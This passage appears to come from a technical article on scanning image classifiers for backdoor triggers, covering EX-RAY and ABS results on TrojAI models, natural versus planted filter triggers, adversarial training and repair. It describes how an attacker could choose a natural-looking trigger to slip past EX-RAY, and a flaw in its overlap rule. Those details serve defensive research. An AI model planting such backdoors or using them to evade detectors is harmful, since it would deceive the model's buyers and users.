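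The example also shows why the exchange has to work in both directions. Suppose a clean model reports a blue sign whenever red is missing, and the recovered filter turns red to grey. If EX-RAY looked only for maps that turn a red sign into a blue one, M₁ might contain only the blue map and M₂ only the red one. With no overlap, the filter would look planted. Turning the blue sign back into a red one requires the red map, so the second condition adds that map to M₁, and the two sets overlap.

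### Results on filter triggers

Across all their tests with ABS on TrojAI and ImageNet models, Liu, Shen and colleagues report that EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms and lost up to 30% of the correct detections. Accuracy rose by 17 to 41 percentage points. The best figures, 100% and no losses, come from a set of just 24 ImageNet models with patch triggers. These are the results for filters:

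| TrojAI round | Filter models still flagged | Clean models still flagged | False alarms removed | Correct detections lost | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 204 of 276 (74%) | 32 of 552 (6%) | 89% | 22% | 63%, 87% |
| Third | 149 of 252 (59%) | 39 of 504 (8%) | 88% | 30% | 53%, 81% |
| Fourth | 242 of 361 (67%) | 46 of 504 (9%) | 88% | 27% | 53%, 81% |

The starting accuracy is low because the search settings are permissive. In all three rounds, ABS alone was less accurate than calling every model clean, which would have been right 67% of the time in the second and third rounds and 58% in the fourth. The final accuracy is therefore more informative than the gain.

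Adding EX-RAY to ABS makes an alarm much more credible. At the third round's error rates, if a model has a 50% chance of containing a filter backdoor before the scan, an alarm raises that chance to 88% with EX-RAY, compared with 56% for ABS alone. If only 5% of the models on offer have such a backdoor, an alarm with EX-RAY raises the chance to about 29%.

EX-RAY doesn't make a pass more reassuring, because it discards many genuine triggers along with the natural ones. With or without it, a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 50% to about 31%.

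These figures may also slightly overstate the method's accuracy. The filter search limits distortion by requiring a minimum SSIM, and the reported results use the most accurate of the three values the researchers tried in each round, which was 0.7 in the second round and 0.8 in the other two. A defender with one unfamiliar model can't choose the value this way. In the second round, a minimum of 0.9 would have reduced the number of detected filter models from 204 to 145.

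Requiring both directions helped less than expected from the argument for it. For filters, EX-RAY was only about one percentage point more accurate than the better of its two one-directional versions. The extra exchange test had a larger effect. Without it, false alarms in the fourth round would have risen from 46 to 93.

The paper's other main result is 80% to 88% accuracy on complex attacks, compared with 50% to 70% for older scanners. This result covers composite triggers, reflections like those in a window, and triggers that the attacker never shows openly during training, but not the filter models. Accuracy in the filter tests was 81% to 87%, but more than half of the models in those tests were clean. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, the same error rates would give 84%, 76% and 79% in the three rounds.

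### Planted triggers that look natural

An attacker who knows about EX-RAY can choose a trigger that resembles the target class. Liu, Shen and colleagues tried this with pieces of a dog picture in models whose target class was "dog". EX-RAY detected all the models with small pieces but only half of the models with a 200-pixel piece. That piece also made clean models classify 70% of images as "dog", so the attacker gained little from planting it.

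The equivalent for filters would be a blue tint when the target is a blue sign. EX-RAY might classify this trigger as natural, but an attacker could still plant it to make a partly effective filter fully reliable. Comparing the tint's success rate in the suspect model with its rate in independently trained models could show whether it was planted.

Another weakness of the overlap rule is that it measures overlap against the smaller mask. Suppose M₁ has a sum of 1 and M₂ contains all of it plus four other maps. The overlap is 100% of the smaller mask, so EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural even though most of M₂ is unrelated to the target class. This could happen with a filter that changes many features at once, so a defender should also check how much of M₂ lies outside M₁.

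### What adversarial training changes

Natural triggers caused so many false alarms in TrojAI's second round that the organisers added adversarial training in the third, to increase the distance between classes.

Adversarial training seems to have helped with patches. At the same limit on patch size, ABS flagged a smaller share of clean models in the third round than in the second. For filters, the share rose from 53% to 66%, although the search settings may have differed. Adversarial training usually protects against small changes to each pixel, but the sepia filter changes some colour values by more than 60 levels.

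Reese and colleagues found signs that strong adversarial training can cause false alarms. Taking each team's best detector, they found clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged, 11 among 144 models in the third round and six among 144 in the fourth. To see what these models had in common, they compared their training settings with those of 10,000 randomly chosen groups of the same size. In the fourth round, only the strength of the adversarial training stood out, and most of the misjudged models had been trained at the highest strength.

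Six models are weak evidence, and about one in 20 settings would stand out by chance at the 95% level they used. But they found a similar pattern in the fifth round, which used text models. They don't claim that adversarial training caused the errors, and many models with equally strong training did not lead to errors.

Adversarial training also gave mixed results on ImageNet. Tao and colleagues searched five adversarially trained ResNet50 models for filter-like triggers. At a training strength of 1, the best trigger worked on only 20% of images, but accuracy on clean images had dropped from 76% to 70%. At a strength of 3, a trigger worked on 60%. A model can therefore still have a natural filter backdoor even if its supplier says it was adversarially trained.

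### Whether a natural weakness counts as a detection

If an attacker can exploit a natural backdoor, it may seem wrong to call its discovery a false alarm. Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by four conditions, none of which concerns its origin:

- The model is accurate on ordinary images.
- A fixed change to the image makes it report the target class.
- The same change works on most images of the source class.
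- A person would still assign the changed image to its original class.

Researchers have compared natural backdoors to software vulnerabilities, which attackers can exploit whether or not a programmer left them on purpose. An attacker needs only the finished model and a few images to find a natural backdoor. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a paper on models that analyse program code, describes natural backdoors as having similar effects to planted ones but coming from a different source and requiring different things of an attacker.

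Reese and colleagues prefer to call an unplanted weakness a "natural vulnerability" because "Trojan" implies intent. To check whether such weaknesses had distorted TrojAI's scores, they optimised patches on models from the eleventh round. Excluding those that rediscovered a planted trigger, the patches succeeded at similar rates on clean and backdoored models. Small patches on the sign, the closest match to the planted polygons, worked less than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers nearly always worked. They conclude that planted triggers are a different class of attack and that the labels "clean" and "poisoned" remain valid.

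That conclusion may not extend to filters, which the researchers didn't optimise in the same way. One of the patches reproduced the effect of a planted Instagram trigger, but that isn't evidence about filters in clean models. The 98% success rate on ImageNet shows that a natural filter can be nearly as effective as a planted one, at least for some pairs of classes. The same TrojAI report says that natural vulnerabilities often led to false positives, which is hard to reconcile with the view that these vulnerabilities didn't affect the scores.

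The disagreement is mostly about the detector's purpose. A buyer checking whether a supplier tampered with a model should count a natural backdoor as a false alarm, as TrojAI does, but someone deciding whether the model is safe to use should count it as a real finding. A scan report can serve both purposes by separately listing the filter, its success rate on new images, and the evidence about whether the weakness was planted.

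Some filters that ABS finds in clean models are neither planted nor natural backdoors. A filter that fails on new images doesn't meet the third condition, and one that would also change a person's answer doesn't meet the fourth.

### What to do about a confirmed finding

If the evidence points to a planted trigger, the safest response is to reject the model. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. Even a successful repair may remove only one backdoor, and some models in TrojAI's fourth round had more than one. A replacement should come from a different supplier and, if possible, be trained on different data.

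Rejection helps less with a natural backdoor, because another model trained on similar data will probably have a similar weakness. Retraining the model on filtered images with their correct labels is then a better first step. In the version that Tao and colleagues tested, the search produces new triggers as the training continues. These are their results for a CIFAR-10 model:

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Filter | Learned style | Patch |
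|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.07% | 47.56% | 89.87% | 94.99% |
| Retrained against patches | 91.04% | 35.93% | 73.28% | 26.93% |
| Retrained against filter-like triggers | 92.02% | 0.00% | 35.83% | 82.12% |

The last three columns give the success rates of natural triggers. Retraining against filter-like triggers stopped the simple filter from working and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. But a learned style still worked on over a third of the images, and a patch worked on most of them.

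*Isolate Trigger* reports similar results with natural triggers in models for digits, traffic signs and faces. Repair reduced the triggers' success rates from between 74% and 90% to below 0.3%. This shows that the repair worked against the recovered triggers, but a new search might still find others.

Natural weaknesses may be harder to remove than planted ones. Liu, Shen and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models with the same budget, then measured how large a patch an attacker would need. The average patch grew from 26 to 60 pixels for natural triggers and from 19 to 97 for planted ones. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points in the clean models and 1 point in the backdoored ones. The researchers suggest fixing planted triggers first, but the experiment was small and didn't include filters.

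A buyer who has only 10 or 20 images per class may be unable to retrain a model without damaging it and may have to ask the supplier to retrain it. Repairs that act on activations need less data, but while FeatureRE removed a filter backdoor almost completely, it did not do as well against several other triggers in later tests.

After any repair, the defender should test the model again as if it were new. The defender should measure clean accuracy and check whether the original filter still works as a trigger, using images not used in the retraining, then run new searches for filter and patch triggers from different starting points. If a search still finds a working trigger, the defender can repeat the repair and tests until the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable, and then reject the model.

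How much remaining risk is acceptable depends on the classes involved. *Isolate Trigger* recommends prioritizing confusions that could cause an accident, such as classifying a "no entry" sign as permission to proceed. For a model that sorts holiday photographs, a filter that still causes misclassification in a few percent of images may not matter.
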